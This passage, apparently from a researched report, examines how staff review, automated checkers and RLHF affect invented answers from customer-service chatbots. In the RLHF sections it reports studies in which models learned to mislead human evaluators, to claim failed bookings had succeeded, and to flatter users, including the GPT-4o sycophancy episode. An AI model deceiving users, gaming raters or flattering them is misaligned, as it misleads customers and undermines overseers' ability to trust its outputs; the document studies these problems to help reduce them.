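A clearer screen can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display people use to check an AI agent's work, adding lists of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A shop that tests a new review screen only by asking staff whether they like it could easily adopt one that doesn't make their reviews more accurate.

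Another approach is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. A reviewer would look up the rule on returning worn boots, note "unworn only, 30 days", and then open the draft. Doing this for every answer would use up most of the time the drafts save, so it makes more sense for refunds and other promises that cost money.

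A shop could also measure its reviewers' catch rate, instead of assuming 70%, by planting invented answers among the drafts and counting how many they catch. If reviewers caught 70 of 100 planted answers, their true catch rate would probably be between about 60% and 80%. The software would have to block the planted answers from reaching customers, even if a reviewer approved them.

It is less certain whether planting errors also makes reviewers more careful. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some tasks contained a fault that the automatic checks exposed. Participants who met a silent fault immediately afterwards fixed it in 12 of 24 cases, but only in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group is very small, but the difference suggests that the effect of a warning fades very quickly, so planting one error a week might do little to keep reviewers attentive.

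The effect of feedback may last longer. The same participants fixed 28% of silent faults in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing their results from the first. Practice could account for some or all of that gain, because every participant got feedback. Still, telling reviewers which planted inventions they missed takes almost no effort.

Time spent may be a better warning sign than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent faults they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes people who accept false information as skimming answers and copying them whole. A shop could check its own records for similar behavior, such as someone approving a long reply about refunds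 in four seconds.

### Software that chooses which answers staff see

Reviewing every answer is expensive and random checks find few problems, so companies use automated checkers to pick out suspicious answers. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one used by the delivery company DoorDash, whose chatbot uses help articles to answer delivery workers' questions. A lightweight program first measures how similar each reply is to the relevant article. If they are not similar enough, a language model checks the reply for unsupported claims, contradictions with the earlier conversation and breaches of company policy. If the reply fails, the system can try again or pass the conversation to a human agent.

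DoorDash says this reduced hallucinations by 90% and severe compliance problems by 99%. The company did not publish the rates before and after, how it counted hallucinations, or how many good replies the system blocked. If it used a similar checker to count hallucinations, the result would leave out any that both checkers missed. The first stage probably also misses some errors. A reply that copies the returns article but changes "30 days" to "45 days" closely resembles the article, so it might never reach the second stage.

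*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, reports the kind of accuracy figures that DoorDash left out. A language model checked AI-drafted replies to patients and labeled the errors in each draft, with up to five similar past messages and the doctors' real replies as a guide. A physician labeled 100 of the same drafts for comparison. At the level of broad error types, the checker found 64% of what the physician found, and 60% of its labels were right. For specific errors, it found 58%, and 44% of its labels were right. Without the past messages, it found only 29% of specific errors.

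Even these figures overstate how well checking would work for a shop, because errors were common in that sample. The physician found at least one in 57 of the 100 drafts. When inventions are rare, false alarms outnumber correct flags. Suppose a checker catches 64% of inventions and wrongly flags 7.5% of good answers, roughly the Stanford checker's rates for broad error types. Out of 10,000 answers with 100 inventions, it would flag 64 inventions and about 740 good answers, so only 8% of its flags would be right.

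The checker would still be worth having. Staff would read about 800 answers a day instead of 10,000 and, at a recognition rate of 70%, would remove 45 inventions. Reading 800 answers at random would remove about six. But 55 inventions would still reach customers, 36 because the checker missed them and 19 because the reviewers did, compared with 30 if staff reviewed every draft. Reviewers who see a dozen false alarms for every real invention may also start to approve every flagged answer, and then the 70% rate would not hold.

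Tests of graders on RAGTruth showed that stricter checkers miss fewer inventions but raise more false alarms. A shop can choose between a strict checker and a lenient one by weighing the harm of a missed invention against the staff time spent reading a false alarm. It might use the strict checker for answers about refunds and the lenient one for answers about opening hours.

Running several checkers together can also help. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but all of them together caught 93. Litvak had created the remaining seven by deleting information from the papers. Litvak did not count false alarms, and pooling several checkers' flags would normally increase them.

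Whichever checker they use, staff should keep reading some of the answers it passes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) supports this with a simulation of the US food assistance program, where staff review cases for payment mistakes. When the AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors, reviewing the flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target for payment errors, and adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that to 25. With an AI that flagged every detectable error, the counts were 21 and 27, so ordinary review helped more when the AI was weak. These results come from assumed inputs, as does the arithmetic for the shop.

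Reading unflagged answers is also the only way to learn what the checker misses. A DoorDash team reads random transcripts and compares its judgments with the automated ones. According to Dropbox's *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale*, staff label a sample of outputs by hand every few weeks and adjust the automated judge when it disagrees with them. Engineers also review 5% to 10% of the test suite themselves for each release.

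Lijo gives a rule for how much evidence a shop would need before it could stop reviewing its chatbot's answers. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 300 answers contain an invention, the shop would have to audit about 900 answers and find none. The rule assumes that auditors catch every invention. If they catch only 70%, 900 clean audits would show with the same confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 210 answers contain one.

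### Taking over a conversation

Handing doubtful answers to staff depends on the system's ability to identify them, which its accuracy alone does not show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 tasks.

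The largest test in real customer service was an August 2024 experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, with 647 support workers and 680,676 chats. Wang, Zhu and colleagues analyzed it in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). Some workers supervised an AI that handled standard requests, while they continued to answer other customers themselves. The rest handled all requests without the AI. Software monitored the AI's chats and called in the supervisor when a request was beyond the AI or the customer sounded frustrated. Supervisors could also step in unprompted.

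The table compares 11,069 of the AI's chats with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Chats | Length of chat | Customer came back within a week about the same issue | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software found a request beyond the AI | 4,879 | +19.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Software detected frustration | 954 | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
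| Supervisor stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No handover | 3,874 | −64.6% | no clear change | −0.86 |

Handover to a worker succeeded when the AI had reached the limit of its abilities, though it made the chat longer. It worked badly when customer frustration triggered it. Those handovers tended to come late in the chat, and the workers wrote fewer messages, replied more slowly and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little hope of rescuing the conversation. Pay may also have played a part. Workers were paid for this type of chat by the number completed, without the quality bonus that applied to other chats, so they earned nothing extra by spending longer on an angry customer.

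The experiment did not measure whether the answers were true. A customer who received a pleasant but false reply about her refund might give it five stars and not come back within the week. The useful trigger for catching invented answers is the first one in the table, a request that the system flags as beyond its abilities. A shop could define such requests to include any policy question for which the search finds no matching page.

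### Correcting the documents

When a reviewer finds an invented answer, writing the missing page can help more customers than deleting the answer, which helps only one, because the page is there for everyone who asks the question later. Delay exposes more customers to the invention. If the chatbot tells 20 people a day about the Comfort Guarantee and the shop takes two weeks to fix its returns page, another 280 customers will read about the guarantee in the meantime.

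Airbnb built the review of draft answers into its support staff's daily work. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's researchers, describes a trial with 40 support workers and more than 5,000 cases. The system offered each worker two draft replies. The worker picked the better one, recorded whether they had used it and why, marked which of the retrieved documents were relevant, and flagged any missing policy. Airbnb used these notes to retrain both the search and the model that writes the drafts.

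The score for correct responses, which covers facts and company policy, rose from 0.851 to 0.882. The company's older method, retraining on notes that people had made outside live work, reached 0.868. Collecting the notes during live work therefore added about 1.4 points, a modest gain. The search improved more, with the share of relevant documents among its top 75 results rising from 63% to 71%. A shop that rents its model can't retrain it, but it can use the same flags to decide which pages to write.

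In a further test with about 2,000 cases, Zhao and colleagues had staff make their notes either during the conversation or after it. Timing made little difference to the quality of the notes, except those on missing policies, where agreement was 76.5% when staff noted them at once and 63.9% when they waited. A worker who has just searched for a rule on worn boots knows exactly what was missing, but she may not remember an hour later.

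A corrected page needs testing, because the model may still give the old answer. At DoorDash, staff add newly found problems to a set of tests that run whenever someone changes the chatbot's instructions, and a failed test blocks the change. However, a single pass is weak evidence that a problem is fixed, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. DoorDash has since said that this makes language models harder to test than the fixed decision trees they replaced. If a chatbot still mentions the Comfort Guarantee one time in 20, it has a 36% chance of getting through 20 test questions without mentioning it.

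### What review costs

Suppose a reviewer costs the shop $24 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each answer, so each review costs 20 cents. The table uses these assumed figures and the earlier recognition rate of 70%.

| Arrangement | Answers read per day | Cost per day | Inventions found per day | Cost per invention found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every draft | 10,000 | $2,000 | 70 | $29 |
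| Approving only what the checker flags | about 800 | $160 | 45 | about $4 |
| Monitoring a 2% sample | 200 | $40 | 1.4 | $29 |

The table leaves out the cost of the checker itself. Monitoring takes as much staff time per invented answer found as approving every draft, and the customer has already read the answer, so monitoring helps by preventing repeats. Thirty seconds per draft may also be too short. At the 2.2 minutes in the earlier example, approving every draft would take 366 hours a day, or about 46 full-time reviewers.

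Clinics have found that reviewing drafts takes up much of the time the drafts save. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing and editing them might cancel out this gain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In live trials, clinicians used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and did not consistently save time, though many felt less burdened.

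Long answers are one reason review is difficult. In July 2026, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* described an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Compared with what clinicians would write, the AI's replies were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate details. A reviewer has to read every sentence of a 169-word draft to be sure that none is false, even when a 34-word answer might have been enough for the customer.

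## How reinforcement learning from human feedback treats true and false answers

Staff review doesn't change the model, so the chatbot can invent the Comfort Guarantee again the next day. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does change the model. It relies on people who read answers much as the shop's reviewers do, except that they usually work for the model's developer and have never seen the shop's returns page.

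### From one comparison to a changed model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning and ranked the model's answers.

Suppose one of the questions is "I wore my boots outside once and they pinch. Can I send them back?" and the model writes two answers. Answer A promises a full refund under a 45-day Comfort Guarantee. Answer B admits that the chatbot has no rule for worn boots and offers to pass the question to a colleague. A contractor, or rater, picks the better one. (To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers at once. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons.)

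The reward model gives each answer a number, its reward, and turns the gap between two rewards into a prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

This is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, there is a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, and if A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If seven in ten raters choose the Comfort Guarantee, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85 in favor of A.

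The developer then adjusts the chatbot to maximize

average reward − β × drift from the starting model

Drift is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before, averaged over the answers the new model gives. The number β sets the weight of the penalty for drift. Without this penalty, training could push the chatbot toward odd answers that the reward model overrates.

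If training worked perfectly, it would multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescale the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give A or B and never gives any other answer. With β at 1, the share of customers who hear about the Comfort Guarantee rises to 70%, the same as the share of raters who liked it. With β at 0.5 it rises to 84%, and with β at 0.1 to 99.98%. When β is small, a moderate preference among raters can therefore lead the chatbot to give the preferred answer nearly every time.

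Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same aim but doesn't need a separate reward model. It works backwards from the ideal result, in which an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability after training and its probability before, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that question. Subtracting one reward from another cancels the shared term. The developer can therefore replace the rewards in the preference formula with the chatbot's own probabilities, and adjust the chatbot directly until it predicts the raters' choices. DPO is simpler to run, but it learns from the same comparisons. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, warn that both methods pick up raters' frequent preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones.

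Neither formula includes the returns page, so an answer's truth affects training only through what raters notice. A rater who looks for the Comfort Guarantee and can't find it will choose B, which lowers A's reward. A rater who doesn't look may well choose A, because it is friendlier and resolves the question. If both answers contain an invention that the rater misses, the comparison rewards the more convincing one.

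Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters could not see where an answer would appear. The raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To save money, the researchers assigned most comparisons to a single rater, so there was rarely a second rater to catch what the first had missed.

### When guessing pays

Suppose the raters' judgments work out to a reward of 1 for an answer that looks right, −1 for an invention they detect, and 0.3 for an abstention. The model does not know the shop's rule, and a guess would be right 20% of the time. If raters catch a share d of inventions, the average reward for guessing is

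0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × [(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−1)] = 1 − 1.6d

This is more than 0.3 whenever d is below 0.7/1.6, or 43.75%. Training therefore pushes the model to guess unless raters catch more than that share of invented answers.

The general condition follows in the same way. Let R be the reward for an answer that looks right, −L the reward for a detected invention, a the reward for abstaining, and p the chance that a guess is right. A guess earns R unless it is both wrong and detected, in which case the model loses R + L compared with getting away with it. The average is R − (1 − p) × d × (R + L), so guessing pays when

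d < (R − a) / [(1 − p)(R + L)]

This assumes that raters never mistake a true answer for an invented one. For the rewards in the example, the table shows how high the model's confidence would have to be for guessing to earn more reward on average than not guessing.

| Share of inventions raters catch | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 35% | 0% |
| 44% | 20% |
| 50% | 30% |
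| 70% | 50% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 100% | 65% |

If raters catch less than 35% of wrong answers, training favors guessing even when the guess is certain to be wrong. The primary care doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught about a third of the faulty ones, which would put them just below that threshold.

A developer can also change the reward for abstaining. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the catch rate that raters need from 44% to 25%, while cutting it to zero raises the needed rate to 62.5%. Ordinary right-or-wrong tests are an extreme case, since a wrong answer carries no penalty and an abstention earns nothing. The needed catch rate is then 1/(1 − p), which exceeds 100% if the guess has any chance of being right. Such a guess therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining, even with a perfect grader, as Mohsin and colleagues also show.

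The reward model learns from the odds of winning each comparison, so lopsided results count for more. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work this out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for answers that agree with a user's mistake, and the same arithmetic applies to invented answers. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten an invented answer beats a cautious one with 60% of the votes, but in the tenth the invention is so blatant that it gets only 1%. The invented answers' average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. The reward model would slightly favor the cautious answers on average, although the inventions won most of the comparisons. This training should therefore be better at removing blatant inventions than plausible ones.

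### What raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much factual errors affect people's ratings. They had several language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and give how-to instructions. One group of crowdworkers marked each output for ten kinds of error, and another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. Across 900 outputs, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and errors in repeating information from the request lowered it much less.

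RLHF may not teach a chatbot to admit ignorance, because the raters gave abstentions a low reward and often failed to penalize invented answers, which favors guessing. A refusal is also much easier to recognize than a false statement. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 on whether an output was a refusal but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

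In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues secretly instructed the models to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the examples themselves for comparison. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text was assertive. They thought the unsure answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Ratings of assertiveness and quality were positively correlated, at 0.68. The researchers' labels are an imperfect standard, since they knew what they were looking for, but the results suggest that raters would put too much trust in a sentence like "Yes! Our 45-day Comfort Guarantee covers worn footwear".

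Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a model is trained on judgments like these. They used two small models. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. People judged 250 outputs from each model before and after the training. The 35 people who judged the story answers had the story and three minutes per question. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

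People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, although the outputs were barely more correct. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
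| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the story model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, so they had not simply become careless.

In the first row, the share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 59% to 35%. With the rewards in the earlier example, a guess with a 20% chance of being right would raise the expected reward at the 35% catch rate but not at 59%. If the effect is real, a developer can't measure raters' catch rate once and rely on it, because training on their judgments may lower it.

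The size of the effect is now in serious doubt. In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the experiment's code never gave the reward model the story when it scored answers to the story questions. The model being trained received only the beginning of the story, which in 86% to 88% of examples was too little to determine the answer. When they reran the training, the model learned to choose the same letter nearly every time. Without the necessary text, a model cannot learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by making its answers more convincing.

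Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three setups by using a newer model, giving it and the reward model the full story, and letting the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text may not have been its only cause. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment, where about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut short.

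The figures in the table are therefore a poor estimate of what a competent developer's RLHF does, but they may be more relevant to invented policies. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team regards the missing information as a realistic part of the design, since real raters often cannot check everything. A rater who compares two replies about boots without the returns page lacks information needed to judge them, much as a reward model does without the story. The repaired experiment suggests that supplying the page would make a large difference.

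More recent evidence suggests that people still judge answers by appearance. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators relied on cues such as an answer's length and number of references, and that dense information made them miss contradictions and factual errors. Their judgments also drifted between rounds of evaluation.

### The pull towards longer and more agreeable answers

A long answer looks thorough, and a rater with limited time cannot check every sentence in it. Hosking and colleagues describe earlier research on programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers attributed this preference to a wordy, chatty style. Wen and colleagues mention another experiment in which training on votes from a question-and-answer site produced longer but worse answers. Mohsin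 and colleagues note that language models used as judges also favor length, so replacing human raters with them doesn't remove the problem.

Longer answers are also more likely to contain an invention. If 3% of a chatbot's claims are invented, independently of each other, a reply with three claims has a 9% chance of containing at least one invention, and a reply with 15 claims has a 37% chance. Yet raters may prefer a reply with paragraphs on exchanges, postage and a guarantee to the short reply "We accept unworn shoes within 30 days", even if those paragraphs contain the false claims.

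A separate problem is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. If a customer asks how to claim a student discount that doesn't exist, a reply that goes along with her is more pleasant to read than a correction. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters might reward such a reply because they like its supportive tone, even when they know the belief is wrong. Others may share the belief, which seems most likely when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers.

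Researchers tested how often reward models favor agreement by adding a user's mistaken guess, or a challenge to the right answer, to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

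They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies led to more agreement with the user's mistake on questions where the reward favored agreement, and to more correction on the rest. The same reward model can therefore make a chatbot more truthful on most questions and less truthful on a large minority. After reinforcement learning, the model agreed with users' mistakes more often overall than before.

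Their analysis also predicts where training will do the most harm. If the starting model is nearly certain to correct a mistake, it rarely agrees with the mistake, so training has few such replies to reinforce. If it is about as likely to agree as to correct, a small difference in reward has a large effect. A model is unlikely to deny that Paris is the capital of France, whatever the customer thinks, but it is much less certain about a particular shop's student discount.

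One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing such replies, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect endorsement, and a reply can endorse a belief without stating it, for example by explaining where to enter the discount code.

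### Raters who can check, and know what to reward

These failures come from what raters can see and what they have been told to value, and a developer can change both. If raters in the earlier example catch 90% of inventions, a guess with a 20% chance of being right gets an average reward of −0.44, compared with 0.3 for abstaining. The same RLHF training would then push the model firmly towards admitting when it doesn't know.

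InstructGPT's excessive caution provides some support for this. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict it, and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and density. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning willingness to admit uncertainty, and the reward model had learned to reward it too. This explanation is plausible, though they did not test it by training another model with different instructions. If it is right, raters can presumably also teach a model an appropriate amount of caution.

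When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the same model again hedged, citing what "some experts" believe, but accepted the false premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that few of their training questions contained false assumptions, and thought that collecting more would help. Cautious wording alone would not have protected a customer who asked about a student discount that didn't exist.

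The reward for abstaining can also be too high. If an abstention earned 0.9 in the earlier example, guessing would earn a higher average reward only when the guess had more than a 95% chance of being correct, even with perfect raters. A chatbot trained that way would decline questions that it would have answered correctly nine times out of ten. Raters therefore need to know when an abstention is right, which is another reason to give them the source. With the returns page beside the two answers, a rater can reward "I don't know" when the page has no rule for worn boots and penalize it when the page has one.

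Raters' time and expertise also matter. Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip questions they lacked the expertise to judge. They also told raters to put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation, which may have weakened the training signal against invented answers. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, well-paid raters, or several raters for each answer. Wen and colleagues also trained models on a reward for actual correctness. Those models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the reward caused the problem. Computing such rewards automatically from fact checks is a separate method.

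Better rating is expensive, and a model developer cannot give raters every shop's policies. The developer can instead give them sample documents, including some that lack the answer, and hope the model learns to answer only from whatever text it receives.

### Training on customers' ratings

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. A customer who taps one is rating a single answer, whereas RLHF usually relies on a comparison of two. *CleanRM* (2026) explains that companies collect single ratings because users of a real product rarely make the effort to compare answers. The ratings are also free and come from the person who asked the question.

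However, a customer rarely knows whether an answer is true when she rates it, so she can catch almost none of the invented ones. The customer with the boots will probably give the Comfort Guarantee a thumbs-up, and she is unlikely to change her rating after the shop rejects her parcel.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk users out of the trip, or to carry on as if there had been no error.

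The experiment favored lying more than real customer ratings would. Another language model played the customers, and each conversation ended before they could discover the lie at the airport, whereas real ratings would include some from customers who found out. But the same incentive exists in a shop, because a false refund confirmation pleases the customer until the money fails to arrive. In a separate setting, where the chatbot acted as a therapist, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, and the model learned to identify them and behave well with everyone else. A random check of its answers could easily have missed the problem.

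OpenAI ran into a milder version of this problem with real users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, but it did not isolate the effect of the ratings. In a small trial before the release, users liked the model, but some expert testers felt it was slightly off.

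Later systems use customers' ratings more cautiously. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training with a reward model based on "Love" reactions from users of Meta's AI chatbot, alongside one for helpfulness, based on expert comparisons, and one for safety. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, rejects ratings as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Its developers found that users often skipped the thumbs-up button after a clarifying question and tapped it after the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. Users also tended to tap it at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or saying good night, which rewarded flattery. The developers now use predicted ratings only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

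The first of these biases is the more troubling one for a shop. When a customer asks about returns, "Have you worn the boots outside?" is often the right reply, and it is much less likely to contain invented information than an immediate promise.

### Training on staff corrections

When an employee corrects a draft by replacing the invented Comfort Guarantee with "unworn shoes only, within 30 days", she creates a pair of answers that differ mainly in whether they are true. Developers can use that pair directly to train a reward model or to run DPO, and they can use the corrected answer as an example for supervised fine-tuning. Airbnb's support staff produced similar data when they chose between drafts.

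Corrections still depend on reviewers recognizing inventions. If reviewers recognize 70% of them and the company treats every draft they approve as a good example, the other 30% enter the training data as answers to imitate. An employee choosing between two drafts that both contain an invention also needs a way to reject both, since choosing either one marks it as the better answer.

The training example should also include the returns page, so that the model does not learn to state limits it has no basis for. When no page exists, an abstention is the better correction, even if the employee knows the answer.

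Staff corrections could also make customers' ratings more useful. *CleanRM* shows that a reward model trained on unreliable ratings tends to memorize the wrong ones, and proposes using a small set of reliable ratings to calibrate the rest. A shop's staff could provide that set by checking a few hundred rated answers, including some with high ratings, against the documents.

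## How much human feedback training has changed factual accuracy

In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, InstructGPT invented things about half as often as GPT-3, the pretrained model it came from, but more than twice as often as the version from just before the RLHF step. The results can therefore support the claim that RLHF reduced invented answers or the claim that it increased them, depending on which earlier model is used for comparison.

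Only testing the same model immediately before and after RLHF isolates its effect. A comparison of an older model with a newer one also reflects everything else the developer changed, such as the pretraining data, the model's size and the example answers used in training. Most published figures come from such comparisons, probably because developers test the products they release and have little reason to publish scores for unfinished versions.

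### InstructGPT with a text to work from

Ouyang and colleagues measured how often models invented information on closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing an article or answering questions about a passage. Contractors read each output and marked whether it contained information that was not in the supplied text. They marked inventions in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's.

The model went through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF between those two measurements. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, also gives results after supervised fine-tuning alone.

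| Measure | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain outputs with an invention | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Outputs appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

On this measure, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, removed about four fifths of the invented answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then more than doubled the number that remained, reversing part of that improvement.

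The announcement gives a figure of 17%, while the paper gives 21%. Both pool models of three sizes, so size does not explain the gap. The gap probably arises because Ouyang and colleagues trained two variants with RLHF, one using only the reward and the other also using ordinary pretraining text to preserve older skills. They usually reserve the name InstructGPT for the second, mixed variant. The announcement seems to do the same, since its toxicity scores are identical to those in the paper's appendix for the largest mixed model. The 21% may therefore describe the reward-only variant, or both variants together. Either figure is more than double the 7.8% measured before RLHF.

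Longer answers could account for some or all of the increase, but how much is unclear. The contractors recorded only whether an output contained an invention, so a longer output had more chances to contain one. If every claim carries the same small risk of being invented, making answers 2.3 times as long would raise the rate from 7.8% to 17.2%. In another test, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model might be writing very short replies, and raters tend to reward length. Even if length explains the whole increase, one false promise in a long reply still misleads the customer who reads it.

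The fall from GPT-3's 41% is also hard to interpret, because GPT-3 often did not attempt the task. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a list of similar requests, such as explaining the theory of gravity. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written for instruction-following models probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They also had few closed-domain examples. Summarization, extraction and questions about a supplied text made up less than 9% of the prompts used to train the reward model, and they pooled results from the three model sizes because their data sets were small.

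Results on SQuADv2, a reading test, are more mixed. The model receives a passage and a question, and should reply "Not in background" if the passage lacks the answer. Without worked examples, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3 out of 100 and the fine-tuned model 57.7. The plain RLHF variant scored 43.7 and the mixed variant 59.9. Scores depend on word overlap with the reference answer, so a correct but wordy reply loses points. Still, the result suggests that training on ordinary text prevented most of the drop RLHF caused on this test.

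Contractors judged 90.2% of InstructGPT's outputs appropriate for a customer assistant, compared with 88.0% for the fine-tuned model (last row of the table). In direct comparisons, they preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. A company choosing a support chatbot by these judgments would have picked InstructGPT, even though it added more unsupported information to a supplied text than the fine-tuned model did. The judgments covered all kinds of prompts, so they cannot be compared directly with the closed-domain results.

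### InstructGPT without a text

TruthfulQA has 817 short questions that many people would answer incorrectly, such as "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" The model answers without being given a document. RLHF about doubled the score on this test, while supervised fine-tuning alone slightly lowered it.

The paper's appendix separates answers that were only true from those that were also informative. The distinction matters because "I have no comment" counts as true. The table below covers the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. In one test, six sample questions with answers came before each question. In the other, Ouyang and colleagues added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Specially trained models graded the answers.

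| Model | True | True and informative | True, with instruction | True and informative, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| After RLHF, plain variant | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| After RLHF, mixed variant (InstructGPT) | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

Without the instruction, RLHF reduced false answers from 48.5% of all questions to 28.8% for InstructGPT. It also raised the share of true answers that were informative, from just over half for the fine-tuned model to nearly all for InstructGPT.

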